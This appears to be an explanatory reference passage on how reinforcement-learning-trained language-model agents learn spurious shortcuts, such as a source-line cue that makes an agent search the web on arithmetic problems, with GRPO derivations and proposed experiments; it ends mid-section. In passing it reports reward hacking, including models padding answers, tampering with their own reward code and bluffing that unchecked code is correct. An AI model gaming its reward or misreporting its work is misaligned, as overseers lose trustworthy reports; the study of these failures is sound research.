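# When agents trained by reinforcement learning pick up spurious shortcuts

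## What counts as a shortcut in an agent trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the results and making the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Several rules of behaviour can produce the same good scores in training, and those that rely on a feature that merely happened to accompany success are shortcuts. A shortcut works as long as the feature accompanies the task, but it produces the wrong behaviour when the feature appears elsewhere.

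Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, deliberately built such a case. They trained a language model on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems and gave it two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter for running code. In one training run, every factual question began with a line giving its source as WEB_INDEX_742, while the mathematics problems had no such line. The line looks like a record number from a web index and has no bearing on whether a question needs a search. After training, the researchers added the line to the start of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and the model searched the web on about 40 per cent of them, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the same problems without the line.

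### Policy, reward and advantage

Training changes the policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and so to every possible response. An agent is a system that acts in steps and gets the result of each step before taking the next. The agents discussed here act through tools. For example, when the model writes a search query between two agreed markers, the software around it runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing from there. The model makes this tool call by writing text, so training can make the call more or less likely, as it can with any other text.

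The reward is the number that a response earns. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the set-up for language models differs from the textbook one in two relevant ways. The model usually receives a single reward for the whole response, and the policy starts out as an already capable model, whereas a textbook agent starts from random behaviour. In the tool experiment, a response earned 1 if the verifier, the program or model that checks answers, judged that its final answer matched the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5 Nano, as the verifier and instructed it to ignore everything before the final answer, so a pointless search did not lower the agent's reward.

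The base model is the model as it stands before the reinforcement learning under discussion. (Lambert, like many others, keeps the phrase for a network that has only learned to continue text. The base model in the tool experiment, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already learned to follow instructions.)

A reward of 1 does not by itself reveal whether a response was any better than the model's usual effort. The advantage supplies the comparison: it measures how much better a response scored than some baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Yang and colleagues used, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and takes the group's average reward as the baseline. For response number i, with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

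Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Yang and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt. Suppose a prompt asks what year a bridge opened. Three responses search the web, and two of those give the right year. The other five answer from memory and are all wrong. Correct responses get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A response's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which is about +1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage, so training also makes the search call in a correct response more likely. The advantages sum to +2.89 for the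 three responses that searched and −2.89 for the five that did not.

So the model becomes more likely to search on prompts like this one. This prompt asks for a fact and also begins with the WEB_INDEX line. The arithmetic above doesn't separate these two features, so the model could become more likely to search on prompts that share either one.

If all eight responses had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt.

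### Correlation, cue and shortcut

The cue is the irrelevant feature, here the source line. A spurious correlation is an association in the training data between a cue and the rewarded behaviour that does not hold once conditions change. A shortcut is a rule the agent has learned that earns reward in training by relying on the cue. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) draws much the same distinction, placing the correlation in the data and the shortcut in the model that bases its decisions on it. A dataset can therefore be full of spurious correlations that a given model never picks up. Even a cue that goes with the right action in every training example can be irrelevant to the task.

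Some spurious correlations exist in the world before anyone collects data. Ducks spend more time near water than sparrows do, so a classifier meant to identify the bird can rely on the pond instead. Others come from how people gather the data, as when the only photographer who signs his pictures happens to photograph waterbirds. Researchers can also introduce them deliberately, as Yang and colleagues did. Finally, an agent can create a spurious correlation through its own regular behaviour, because its actions affect what it observes. Researchers call this policy confounding.

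Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced the bird example in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, along with the usual way of describing uneven data. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water and land, usually matching the background to the type of bird. The combinations of bird and background form four groups, two majority groups in which they match and two minority groups in which they don't. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way reached 97.3 per cent accuracy on average but 60.0 per cent on its worst group.

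The same bookkeeping applies to the training run with the source line:

| | With the source line | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions | 500 | 0 |
| Mathematics problems | 0 | 500 |

Both minority groups are empty. The agent never saw a mathematics problem with the line, so no training example penalized the rule "search when the line is there". No example required that rule either, because a policy that searched whenever a question asked for a fact would have earned the same reward.

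*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder or different conditions. Ordinary held-out test data cannot expose them, because the cue and the answer still occur together there. When an agent uses tools, a shortcut may also cause no visible failure. The agent may search, ignore the results, do the sum and give the right answer, so a check of accuracy alone will miss the shortcut.

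For this reason Yang and colleagues define the shortcut by the choice of tool. Write x for the part of the prompt that matters to the task, a for the cue, T for the tool the agent chooses, S for the particular tool under suspicion, π for the policy's probabilities and R for the reward. The policy has what they call a "tool spurious correlation" when two conditions hold:

π(T = S | x, a) ≫ π(T = S | x)

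P(R = 1 | x, T = S) ≤ P(R = 1 | x, T ≠ S)

The first condition is that adding the cue to the question makes the agent much more likely to call the tool. The second is that calling the tool on that question does not raise the chance of reward. An action's reward gap on a prompt is the expected reward of taking the action minus that of not taking it, so the second condition requires a reward gap of zero or less. Yang and colleagues decided not to require that an agent hardly ever earn the reward when it calls the tool, because an agent that searches and then solves the problem anyway still gets a reward of 1.

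The second condition is needed because following a bad rule can look just like good judgement. Suppose the source line makes the agent search more on factual questions, where searching helps. The agent may well be following the same bad rule, but we can only detect it on questions where searching doesn't help.

The sign ≫ does not specify how much larger one side must be, so in practice experimenters measure the difference. They run a set of questions that do not require the tool, each with and without the cue, and subtract the rate of tool calls without the cue from the rate with it. The result, in percentage points, is the cue effect. For the source line on arithmetic problems, the rates were 40.1 and 0.9 per cent, a cue effect of 39.2 points.

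The cue effect tests only the first condition of the definition. The choice of questions relies on the assumption that a web search does not help with arithmetic word problems. This is plausible, and accuracy was slightly lower with the line (83.0 per cent) than without it (84.4 per cent), but those figures compare prompts with and without the line, not responses with and without a search.

A positive cue effect also does not prove that the agent learned anything. Some tags might prompt a search by their wording alone, even in the base model. In this case, the line changed the base model's search rate by only 0.1 points, and that of a model trained on the same questions without any line by 1.4 points. Training with the line must therefore explain the rest of the 39.2-point effect.

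### Overuse of tools and faulty rewards

Language models often call tools needlessly, even without a cue. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), the small Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), Zeng, You and colleagues define overuse as calling a tool when the model's own knowledge is sufficient or when the call adds no information. They found that reinforcement learning can make overuse worse. As they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward only for correct final answers, its tool use on competition mathematics rose from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of calls.

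Part of their explanation is that a call is worth making when it raises the probability of a correct answer by more than the penalty for the call, measured in units of reward. If the reward includes no such penalty, even a gain of one in ten thousand is enough to justify the call.

Overuse of that sort differs from a shortcut because it has a small positive reward gap on the prompt where it happens. A shortcut call has no reward gap there, and the agent makes it because the same call earned reward on other prompts that carried the cue. The two also differ in measurement, since an agent that searches on every question is wasteful but has a cue effect of zero.

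Shortcuts and overuse still overlap. Under Zeng and colleagues' definition, the searches on arithmetic problems also count as overuse, of the kind they label irrelevant. A shortcut is therefore one possible cause of overuse, and the number of calls alone is not enough to distinguish it from other causes.

A faulty reward is the other problem closely related to shortcuts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective, which is what the developers want, from the proxy reward used in training. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the policy towards outputs that score higher on the proxy and worse on the true objective. If a scoring model gives long answers higher scores, for example, the agent learns to pad its answers, which is exactly what the faulty reward encourages.

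An agent can learn a shortcut even when the reward function is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, a second bot that knew the order also visited the spheres, and the agent learned to use it as a cue and follow it, although the reward function never rewarded following. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its past reward.

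One way to tell the two apart is to keep applying the training reward in the new situation. The padded answer still scores well. The agent following the wrong bot loses points, and the agent that searches the web when given an arithmetic problem scores no higher than it would have without searching.

The literature does not distinguish shortcuts from reward hacking this sharply. Geirhos and colleagues count as shortcut learning a Tetris program that paused the game so as never to lose, which is an exploit of the reward. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking. This overlap is partly justified, because each failure can lead to the other. Many rewards come from a reward model, a network trained on human judgements of quality, which can learn shortcuts of its own. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling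 in RLHF* (2026) lists response length, formatting and sycophantic agreement among the features that reward models wrongly associate with high reward. The reward model's shortcut then gives the agent a faulty reward. Reward hacking can also lead to shortcut learning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites models that were trained in settings that rewarded minor exploits such as flattery and that occasionally went on to tamper with the code of their own reward.

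Even the case of the source line is slightly ambiguous. If the designer dislikes unnecessary searches, then a reward that gives 1 to a correct answer with or without a search is incomplete. But the reward is no higher when the agent searches on an arithmetic problem, so the case still counts as a shortcut.

### Uneven data, or skill as well?

The bird photographs suggest that uneven data are enough to produce a shortcut. The network was trained on very few examples in which the bird and background didn't match, and it relied on the background. If agents learn the same way, one could predict their shortcuts by counting the examples in each group.

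Yang and colleagues think that the agent must also first be good at whatever the cue comes to trigger. Their data were equally lopsided for both tools, but a shortcut formed for search and not for Python, which they attribute to the agent having learned to use only the search tool well. "Good" could mean either that the agent already succeeds often or that it improves over the course of training. Under GRPO the two can conflict, because a model that gets all eight responses to a prompt right receives no update from that prompt, whatever cue it contains.

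## The tool-use experiment: shortcuts for search, none for Python

Yang and colleagues trained the same model many times, changing which cue marked which kind of question. The WEB_INDEX shortcut came from one of these runs. Their claim that a shortcut also requires skill depends at least as much on the runs that produced no shortcut.

### The set-up

Every run began with the same base model and used the same even mix of factual questions and mathematics problems. The factual questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of queries people typed into Google. The mathematics problems came from DeepMath, a collection of hard problems. Its compilers kept only problems that they rated at difficulty level 5 or higher and whose final answer they could verify (*DeepMath-103K*, 2025). The agent could search, run Python, do both or do neither on any question.

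Each run lasted 30 steps. At every step, the researchers sampled eight responses to each of 64 questions. A full run therefore used 1,920 questions, just under two passes through the data, and produced 15,360 responses. The researchers switched off the penalty that usually keeps a model close to its starting point, so the updates depended only on the reward. *VerlTool* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the open-source framework that ran the training, and some of its results matter for interpreting this experiment.

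Yang and colleagues chose six cues. Three were meant to suggest a search: the WEB_INDEX line, a label reading REFERENCE, and the word "answer" in angle brackets. The other three were meant to suggest code: a label reading CODE; a label with the word Cell, which heads a block of code in a computing notebook; and the file path /usr/bin, where Unix systems keep programs.

In the main runs, a search-like cue marked every factual question or a code-like cue marked every mathematics problem, and the other 500 questions had no cue. In the swapped runs the cues traded places, so that a code-like cue marked the factual questions or a search-like cue marked the mathematics. Each combination of cue and task had its own training run, with one random seed. (Further runs with the answer tag weakened the correlation, and others added a reward for calling tools only when necessary.)

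To look for search shortcuts, the researchers counted web searches on mathematics problems that the agent had not seen in training, taken from DeepMath and from GSM8K, the source of the grade-school arithmetic problems. To look for Python shortcuts, they counted Python calls on unseen factual questions from Natural Questions and from 2Wiki, where an answer requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They measured the cue effect in each trained agent, in the base model and in a model trained on the same questions without any cue.

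### The cue effects

The table groups the runs by whether accuracy on the marked task improved in training and whether the cue's meaning suited the tool. It gives the range of cue effects in each of the four groups, in percentage points.

| | Cue suggests the tool that suits the task | Cue suggests the other tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions marked in training (accuracy rose); searches counted | 7.7 to 39.2 | 0.0 to 3.5 |
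| Mathematics marked in training (accuracy did not rise); Python calls counted | close to the baselines | −1.2 to 2.2 |

Only search-like cues on factual questions produced a clear shortcut. All six measurements in that group, from three cues tested on two sets of problems, were positive. Each cue had its own training run, so the evidence that the shortcut exists does not depend on a single run.

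When code-like cues marked the mathematics questions, their effects on Python calls stayed close to those in the base model and the model trained without a cue. Even in those two models the effects reached about 5 points, because a string at the start of a question can slightly change a model's behaviour even if it never appeared in training. The experiment could therefore have missed a Python shortcut of one or two points, but not one as large as the WEB_INDEX effect.

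The swapped runs are worth seeing one by one. These are the cue effects on new questions from the two collections used in training:

| Cue and the task it marked | Calls counted | Base model | Trained without a cue | Trained with the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell, factual | Searches on DeepMath | −0.4 | −2.2 | +3.5 |
| CODE, factual | Searches on DeepMath | −0.2 | −2.1 | +0.1 |
| /usr/bin, factual | Searches on DeepMath | −0.2 | −1.9 | +0.4 |
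| Answer tag, mathematics | Python calls on Natural Questions | −0.8 | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| WEB_INDEX, mathematics | Python calls on Natural Questions | +0.1 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| REFERENCE, mathematics | Python calls on Natural Questions | +2.3 | +3.1 | −0.3 |

On GSM8K, no code-like cue raised the search rate by more than 0.5 points. On 2Wiki, the search-like cues changed the rate of Python calls by between −0.6 and +2.2 points. The largest change was smaller than the 3.2 points that the same cue produced in the model trained without it.

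Cell is the only swapped cue that might have had a real effect. The agent searched on 5.3 per cent of DeepMath problems with the cue and 1.8 per cent without it. The agent trained without a cue searched slightly less when Cell was present, and relative to that agent the increase is 5.7 points. This evidence is probably too weak to call the effect a shortcut, and Yang and colleagues treat it as noise. The comparisons for all three code-like cues also use the same baseline: the agent trained without a cue searched on 2.4 per cent of unmarked DeepMath problems. A chance error in that figure would shift all three comparisons together.

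### Why Yang and colleagues point to competence

Over the 30 steps, accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent, while accuracy on the mathematics stayed between 45 and 50 per cent. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to use search reliably on the factual questions but did not learn to use Python reliably on the mathematics. On their account, training can tie a cue only to behaviour that the agent has already acquired. They limit this claim to the conditions they tested and say only that the finding "suggests" a role for competence.

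In the swapped runs, the search-like strings marked mathematics problems and produced no additional Python calls, so the objection that these strings might just be more conspicuous and trigger whichever tool is paired with them does not hold.

The swapped runs also provide the cleanest comparison in the study, because only the cue string changed. When a code-like cue marked the factual questions, the agent trained on the same 500 questions and had the same tool to learn, but the cue effect fell from as much as 39.2 points to at most 3.5. This is good evidence that the cue's meaning matters. It also shows that competence is not enough to produce a shortcut, since the agent was learning to search on these questions and the cue marked them perfectly.

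No pair of runs isolates competence in the same way. The runs that produced the search shortcut and those that produced no Python shortcut differ in tool, task, cue and test questions. The code-like cues also failed on both factual questions and mathematics, so one could explain the results in all four groups without referring to skill. Perhaps this model picks up those particular strings poorly, and perhaps the search-like strings failed on mathematics because they suggested the wrong tool. This explanation is not obviously better than the paper's, but a clear effect in only one group cannot rule it out.

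### What "not learned" means here

The model started out stronger at mathematics, the task that Yang and colleagues describe as poorly learned, than at question answering. Before any training, and without a cue, the base model solved 58.2 per cent of the DeepMath test problems and 90.0 per cent of those from GSM8K, but answered only 25.4 per cent of the Natural Questions test items and 27.8 per cent of those from 2Wiki.

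After training without a cue, the agent correctly answered 56.4 per cent of the DeepMath problems and 55.2 per cent of the Natural Questions items (57.2 in another comparison). These accuracies are about the same, so if task competence means how often the agent gets the answer right, its final level cannot explain why the agent learned a shortcut for search but not for Python. The tasks did differ in how much the agent improved. Its accuracy roughly doubled on Natural Questions but did not measurably change on DeepMath. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 0.2, which fits a test set of 500 questions, and a two-point difference on a set of that size is within sampling error.

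Yang and colleagues could reply that they mean competence with the tool, and that the agent may solve problems without Python while still using Python poorly. That is fair, but accuracy doesn't measure competence with a tool either. An agent can become more accurate for reasons unrelated to the tool, and it can use a tool well without becoming more accurate if its accuracy was already as high as the tool could make it.

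*Search-R1* (2025), for example, trained Qwen2.5 models to answer factual questions with a search engine and, for comparison, used reinforcement learning without one. The 7B instruction-following model scored 13.4 per cent on Natural Questions when it answered directly, 27.0 per cent after reinforcement learning without search, and 42.9 per cent after GRPO with search. Nearly half of the total gain therefore required no searching. *Search-R1* used different training and stricter marking from the experiment with cues, so the proportions may not carry over. Still, a good deal of a rise from 45 to 75 per cent in accuracy could come from improvement in something other than search.

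*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) offers a way to break down such a gain. The study covers models that can crop and enlarge an image before answering a question about it. It separates the questions a model can answer unaided from those it cannot, then measures how often the model calls the tool in each group and how the calls affect its answers. A call may correct an answer that would have been wrong or spoil one that would have been right. Adding a small bonus for correct responses that used the tool increased both kinds of call, which suggests that the bonus mainly made the model call the tool more often rather than choose its calls better. The same analysis of search and Python calls would show whether the agent with the search shortcut had become skilled at searching and whether its Python calls were as poor as the authors suppose.

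### Skill, benefit and habit

Even if the agent was more skilled with search than with Python, the two cases differed in at least two other ways. Searching probably helped more on factual questions than Python did on mathematics, and the agent may also have called the search tool more often.

The reward gap is how much a tool helps on a given prompt. A model with 7 billion parameters may be unable to answer a question about an obscure film without looking it up. A DeepMath problem often needs an idea before a calculation, and Python can only do the calculation. Jiang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematical model related to the one in the experiment, averaged 57.3 per cent across six sets of problems without Python and 53.3 per cent with it. Python raised accuracy from 16.7 to 30.0 per cent on problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, but lowered it from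 95.2 to 88.8 per cent on GSM8K.

If calling Python helped the agent about as much as it hurt, GRPO would have done little to make Python calls more likely, with or without a cue. No shortcut would form, and accuracy would stay flat. The small net benefit would then explain both results, and neither would have caused the other.

Changes in tool use during training fit this explanation. When Jiang and colleagues trained an agent to write database queries, it could execute a query before submitting it, and the reward depended only on whether the final query was correct. The number of calls dropped quickly after a few dozen steps because the agent learned to manage without them. In training on web research, the number rose sharply. Jiang and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much each task depends on the tool, though the web research run is weaker evidence because its reward included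 a bonus of 0.1 for calling a tool. When Jiang and colleagues trained their own mathematics agent, also on DeepMath problems, they added a term to the reward to encourage it to explore Python. Yang and colleagues rewarded only the final answer.

Habit, meaning how often the agent calls the tool, is a separate matter. An agent in reinforcement learning learns from the responses it writes as well as the questions it is given. A code-like cue on every mathematics problem is perfectly correlated with mathematics, but its correlation with running Python depends on how often the agent runs Python on those problems. If the agent solves most of them without Python, few of its responses to problems with the cue contain a Python call, and training has few opportunities to connect the call with the cue.

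This changes the meaning of the claim that uneven data alone do not produce a shortcut. The prompts were equally uneven for the two tools, but the responses may not have been, and training rewards the responses.

*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes a computer-operating agent that learned to call tools more often without learning to use them well. With a reward bonus for using tools, its tool use rose from 0.02 to 0.29, even when it always took its most probable action. Its accuracy did not change on seven spreadsheet tasks held back from training, all of which called for a tool. The calls ran without technical errors 98 to 100 per cent of the time, but they did the wrong thing. None of 23 attempts to find and replace text by pattern had the intended effect, nor did any of 16 attempts to convert a format. The theory that competence enables shortcuts predicts that a cue should not come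 to trigger such an agent's calls, because it has a strong habit of calling tools but no skill in using them. A theory based on habit predicts that a cue could.

The cues for the two tools also appeared on different kinds of questions. The search-like cues appeared on mathematics problems, where the agent had gained no strong new habit in training. The code-like cues appeared on factual questions, and the agent had just spent 30 steps learning to search on such questions. A cue for Python therefore had to compete with a newly trained habit of searching, while a cue for search mostly had to compete with reasoning without tools. The agent can make both kinds of call in one response, so searching doesn't rule out using Python, but the habit would make any Python shortcut the agent had acquired harder to detect.

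### The order of events

"The agent must first be good at using the tool" also implies that skill comes before the shortcut. Yang and colleagues tracked accuracy throughout training but measured the cue effect only afterwards. The shortcut could have appeared before the agent was good at searching, or grown at the same pace as that skill, and the final measurements would look the same.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) examined how networks trained on labelled examples learn the feature that determines the right answer and a spurious one that merely accompanies it. The periods in which they learned the two features could not always be separated. The networks also learned the right feature more slowly when the spurious correlation was stronger or the spurious feature was simpler, so a shortcut can affect how a skill is learned, as well as the reverse. Those networks had no tools to master. An agent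 that has never made a successful search might be different, because it has no rewarded search for the spurious cue to accompany. Even so, a handful of successful searches in the opening steps of training could be enough to start a shortcut, well before the agent is competent.

The single seed per run matters here too, more for some results than others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, accepts a single seed when measurements within the run can bound the variation. It rejects one for a two-point accuracy gain, because differences between seeds are likely to be larger. By this standard, a single seed is enough to support the 39.2-point effect, but not to separate the smallest effect counted as a shortcut (7.7 points) from the largest counted as noise (3.5 points).

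Yang and colleagues' results hint at how much their measurements vary. On 2Wiki questions with no cue, the agent trained without a cue scored 53.2 per cent in two of the comparisons and 48.8 per cent in the third. The training data and questions should have been the same each time, so the 4.4-point gap presumably comes from variation between runs of the training or the test.

### How far the cue's meaning matters

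The finding about meaning is better supported than the one about competence, but none of the six cues was neutral. A code-like label on a factual question suggests something other than a search, and training may have had to overcome that. The experiment therefore compares a helpful meaning with a misleading one and does not show what effect a meaningless string would have had.

Meaningless cues do have an effect in other settings. *Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a model of similar size, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, to rate image quality. Each prompt included a cue, which in one set of runs matched the image's true quality on about 90 per cent of the training images. The control runs shuffled the same cues at random. After training, the researchers gave the model the same image with each version of the cue. Saying that the image came from a good source rather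 than a bad one raised the rating by 1.36 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Swapping one arbitrary letter for another, A or B, changed it by 0.11 points, and repeating a neutral sentence eight times instead of once changed it by 0.59 points. In the control runs, every cue changed the rating by less than 0.01 points.

Meaning made the shortcut much stronger in that experiment, in agreement with Yang and colleagues, but it was not required. The result was even starker with supervised training. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026), fine-tuned models followed even a nonsense word on at least 99 per cent of test items. These results make it unlikely that a cue must resemble the tool in meaning before reinforcement learning can pick it up. They do not refute the weak effects of the swapped cues, because rating an image differs from deciding whether to call a tool, and a graded score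 can reveal small influences that a yes-or-no decision would hide.

It is also unclear how closely the search-like cues resembled searching. Yang and colleagues sorted the cues by judgement. WEB_INDEX is easy to classify as search-like, but the answer tag is harder. *Search-R1* prompts the model to put its final answer inside such a tag and uses a different tag for search queries, so the answer tag seems to belong at the end of any task, including mathematics. Yet with the tag on every factual question, the agent's search rate on DeepMath rose by 21.7 points.

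Counting the base model's tool calls when it is given the cues is not a reliable measure of semantic alignment. WEB_INDEX barely changed the base model's search rate on GSM8K, but the model almost never searches on those problems, so a cue could make a search a hundred times more probable and still produce hardly any. Comparing the probability that the model assigns to starting a search with and without the cue would be more sensitive.

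### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The simplest improvement is to vary only how well the agent searches, keeping the tool, questions and cue the same. Researchers could train the agent on factual questions without a cue and save copies after 0, 10, 20 and 30 steps. They could then add the WEB_INDEX line to the factual questions, train every copy for the same number of further steps, and measure the cue effect on arithmetic problems every few steps.

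If the shortcut requires a high level of skill to form, the copies with more practice should acquire it sooner, and the untrained copy should show no shortcut until it searches reliably. If the shortcut instead depends on improvement, the copy with 30 steps of practice should pick up the weakest one, because it has the least left to learn. Frequent measurements would also show whether skill comes before the shortcut.

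This design doesn't separate skill from benefit, because an agent that writes better queries gets more out of each search. One could instead start every run from the same saved copy of the agent and vary the search engine, so that it returns a useful passage on 20, 50 or 80 per cent of calls. The agents would then start with the same skill and differ only in how much they benefit from searching. If the shortcut grew with the quality of the search engine, that would suggest that the reward gap causes it. The comparison would have to come early in training, before the agents with the poor search engine stop searching.

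The experiment could also be repeated on problems where Python helps more. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers, for example, is hard for a small language model without tools but takes one line of code. If a code-like cue marked problems of this kind, accuracy would presumably rise as the agent began using Python. If the agent then learned a Python shortcut, that would show that the original result was due to the particular math problems used, not to Python. If it still learned no shortcut, the code-like strings themselves might be the reason, and the next test would be to mark the same problems with a search-like or meaningless string.

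Researchers could test the habit explanation with a bonus like the one in *Screenshots or Tools?*. They would first reward the agent for calling Python on problems where the calls do not help, until it calls Python often. They would then withdraw the bonus before introducing the cue, because otherwise the reward would favour the unnecessary calls and the result would be reward hacking. If the cue still came to trigger Python calls, frequent use without skill would be enough to produce the shortcut. If it did not, the habit explanation would be much less plausible.

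Yang and colleagues ran their 30 steps on four H100 graphics processors, so even without a large laboratory, researchers could realistically repeat each condition with several seeds. Repetition is most needed where the expected effect is only a few points.

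## How a training update ties a cue to an action

Skill, benefit and habit could each explain why the agent learned a shortcut for search but not for Python. All three are factors in one formula for how much a training step raises or lowers the probability of a tool call.

### The push from one prompt

Suppose the agent has a single yes-or-no choice on each prompt, to call the tool or not. Let h be the probability of the call, μ₁ the average reward with the call and μ₀ the average reward without it. The expected reward on the prompt is

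J = hμ₁ + (1 − h)μ₀

GRPO belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which change a model's parameters in the direction that raises J fastest. The algebra is simplest with the log-odds of the call, z = log(h / (1 − h)), which is 0 when h is one half and grows without limit as h approaches 1. A small increase in z raises h by h(1 − h) times as much, so

dJ/dz = h(1 − h)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The last factor is the reward gap. Training pushes the agent towards whichever choice earns more reward. The push is strongest when the agent is undecided, because h(1 − h) is 0.25 at a call probability of 50 per cent but falls to 0.09 at 90 per cent and about 0.01 at 99 per cent.

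Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the corresponding result for GRPO. (They wanted to predict when a model learns to bluff, for example by declaring a program correct when nothing checks that claim.) They add up the advantages of all the responses in a group that took the action. For n independent responses, the expected total is

(n − 1) h(1 − h)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The factor is n − 1 rather than n because each response's own reward is included in the average it is compared with. For the question about the bridge, three of eight responses searched, and two of those three were right. If these were the agent's true rates, the expected push towards searching would be 7 × 0.234 × 0.667, or about 1.09. The actual push from that group was 1.25 before dividing by the standard deviation.

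Bottman and Oblomkov left out that division, which the usual form of GRPO includes. With rewards of 0 and 1, the division cannot reverse the expected push on a prompt, because all the correct responses in a group share one positive advantage and all the wrong ones share one negative advantage. The direction therefore depends only on whether calls are more common among the correct responses. The division does change how much each group counts. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) reports that in groups of 16, a lone correct response gets an advantage of 3.87, while a correct response in an evenly split group gets 1.

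### How the cue gets its share

Nothing in this calculation identifies the feature that made the call worthwhile. The consequence is easiest to see in the simplest learner that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, analysed, a unit that computes the log-odds of an action as a weighted sum of its inputs. After each trial, the weight on input j changes by

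Δwⱼ = α(r − b)(y − h)fⱼ

Here α is the step size, r is the reward, b is a baseline, y is 1 if the unit took the action and 0 if it did not, and fⱼ is the value of the input. Averaged over the two choices, (r − b)(y − h) equals h(1 − h)(μ₁ − μ₀), the same push as before, and the baseline cancels out. The update multiplies this push by each input's value, so the weight of an absent feature, whose value is 0, does not change, while the weights of all features present with the value 1 change by the same amount, whether or not those features are related to the reward.

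A toy example, invented for this reference and not modeled on any particular experiment, illustrates the effect. The agent's log-odds of searching are the sum of a constant, a cue weight added when the cue is present, and a task weight added when the question is factual. All three start at 0, so the agent initially has a 50% chance of searching on any prompt. Half the training prompts are factual questions that all carry the cue, and searching on them raises the chance of reward by 0.30. The other half are mathematics problems without the cue, where searching doesn't affect the chance of reward.

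On a factual prompt the push is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. Factual prompts make up half the data, so the average push on each weight is 0.0375, and one step of size 20 moves each weight to 0.75. The mathematics problems contribute nothing. The agent's search rates are now as follows:

| Prompt | In training? | Log-odds | Search rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual, with cue | yes | 2.25 | 90% |
| Factual, without cue | no | 1.50 | 82% |
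| Mathematics, with cue | no | 1.50 | 82% |
| Mathematics, without cue | yes | 0.75 | 68% |

The cue effect on mathematics is 14 points. Searching has also become more common on mathematics problems without the cue, which is ordinary overuse. This happens because the constant is present on every prompt, so its weight increases along with the others.

The agent has also learned the legitimate rule and searches on most factual questions when the cue is missing. The weights on the cue and the task increased equally because no training prompt contained one without the other.

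### The reward gap and the competence finding

If the reward gap on factual questions is 0 and everything else is the same, all three weights stay at 0, even though the cue still marks every factual question and no mathematics problem. In general, the expected change in the cue weight is proportional to the share of prompts that carry the cue, multiplied by the average of h(1 − h) times the reward gap over those prompts. A correlation between cue and task therefore affects the cue weight only if the action changes the reward on prompts that carry the cue.

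This is one possible explanation for the finding that Yang and colleagues attribute to competence. In the toy example, the agent makes 40 more searches per hundred factual questions, and each raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.30, so accuracy rises by 12 points. The searches themselves don't improve. The toy agent has no skill to learn, so the reward gap alone produces both the rise in accuracy and the shortcut.

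Skill does enter the formula, through μ₁, since an agent that writes better queries earns more when it searches. But what counts is the difference from μ₀, the reward the agent gets without the tool. The two explanations therefore disagree about some agents:

| Success with the tool | Success without it | Reward gap | If competence decides | If the gap decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 45% | 0.30 | shortcut | shortcut |
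| 90% | 90% | 0 | shortcut | none |
| 15% | 5% | 0.10 | none | shortcut, slowly |

Yang and colleagues do not report the reward gap for either tool, so we can't use their results to choose between these columns. A simple way to measure the gap would be to have a saved copy of the agent answer the same questions twice, once with a tool call required and once with the tool disabled.

The size of the update depends on the benefit of the action multiplied by h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the agent already takes that action. An agent that runs Python on 2 per cent of mathematics problems will make no Python call in 85 per cent of its groups of eight attempts, and those groups cannot make the call more likely, however useful it would have been. A Python shortcut could therefore have failed to form because calling Python had too little benefit, because the agent tried it too rarely,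 or both.

The reward gap may explain the difference between the tools, but it can't explain the difference between the cues. Searching was just as useful on the factual questions whichever string marked them. If the gap were the only cause, a code-like string on those questions should have gained as much weight as the WEB_INDEX line, but the agent hardly responded to the code-like strings.

### Cues are learned while the agent is undecided

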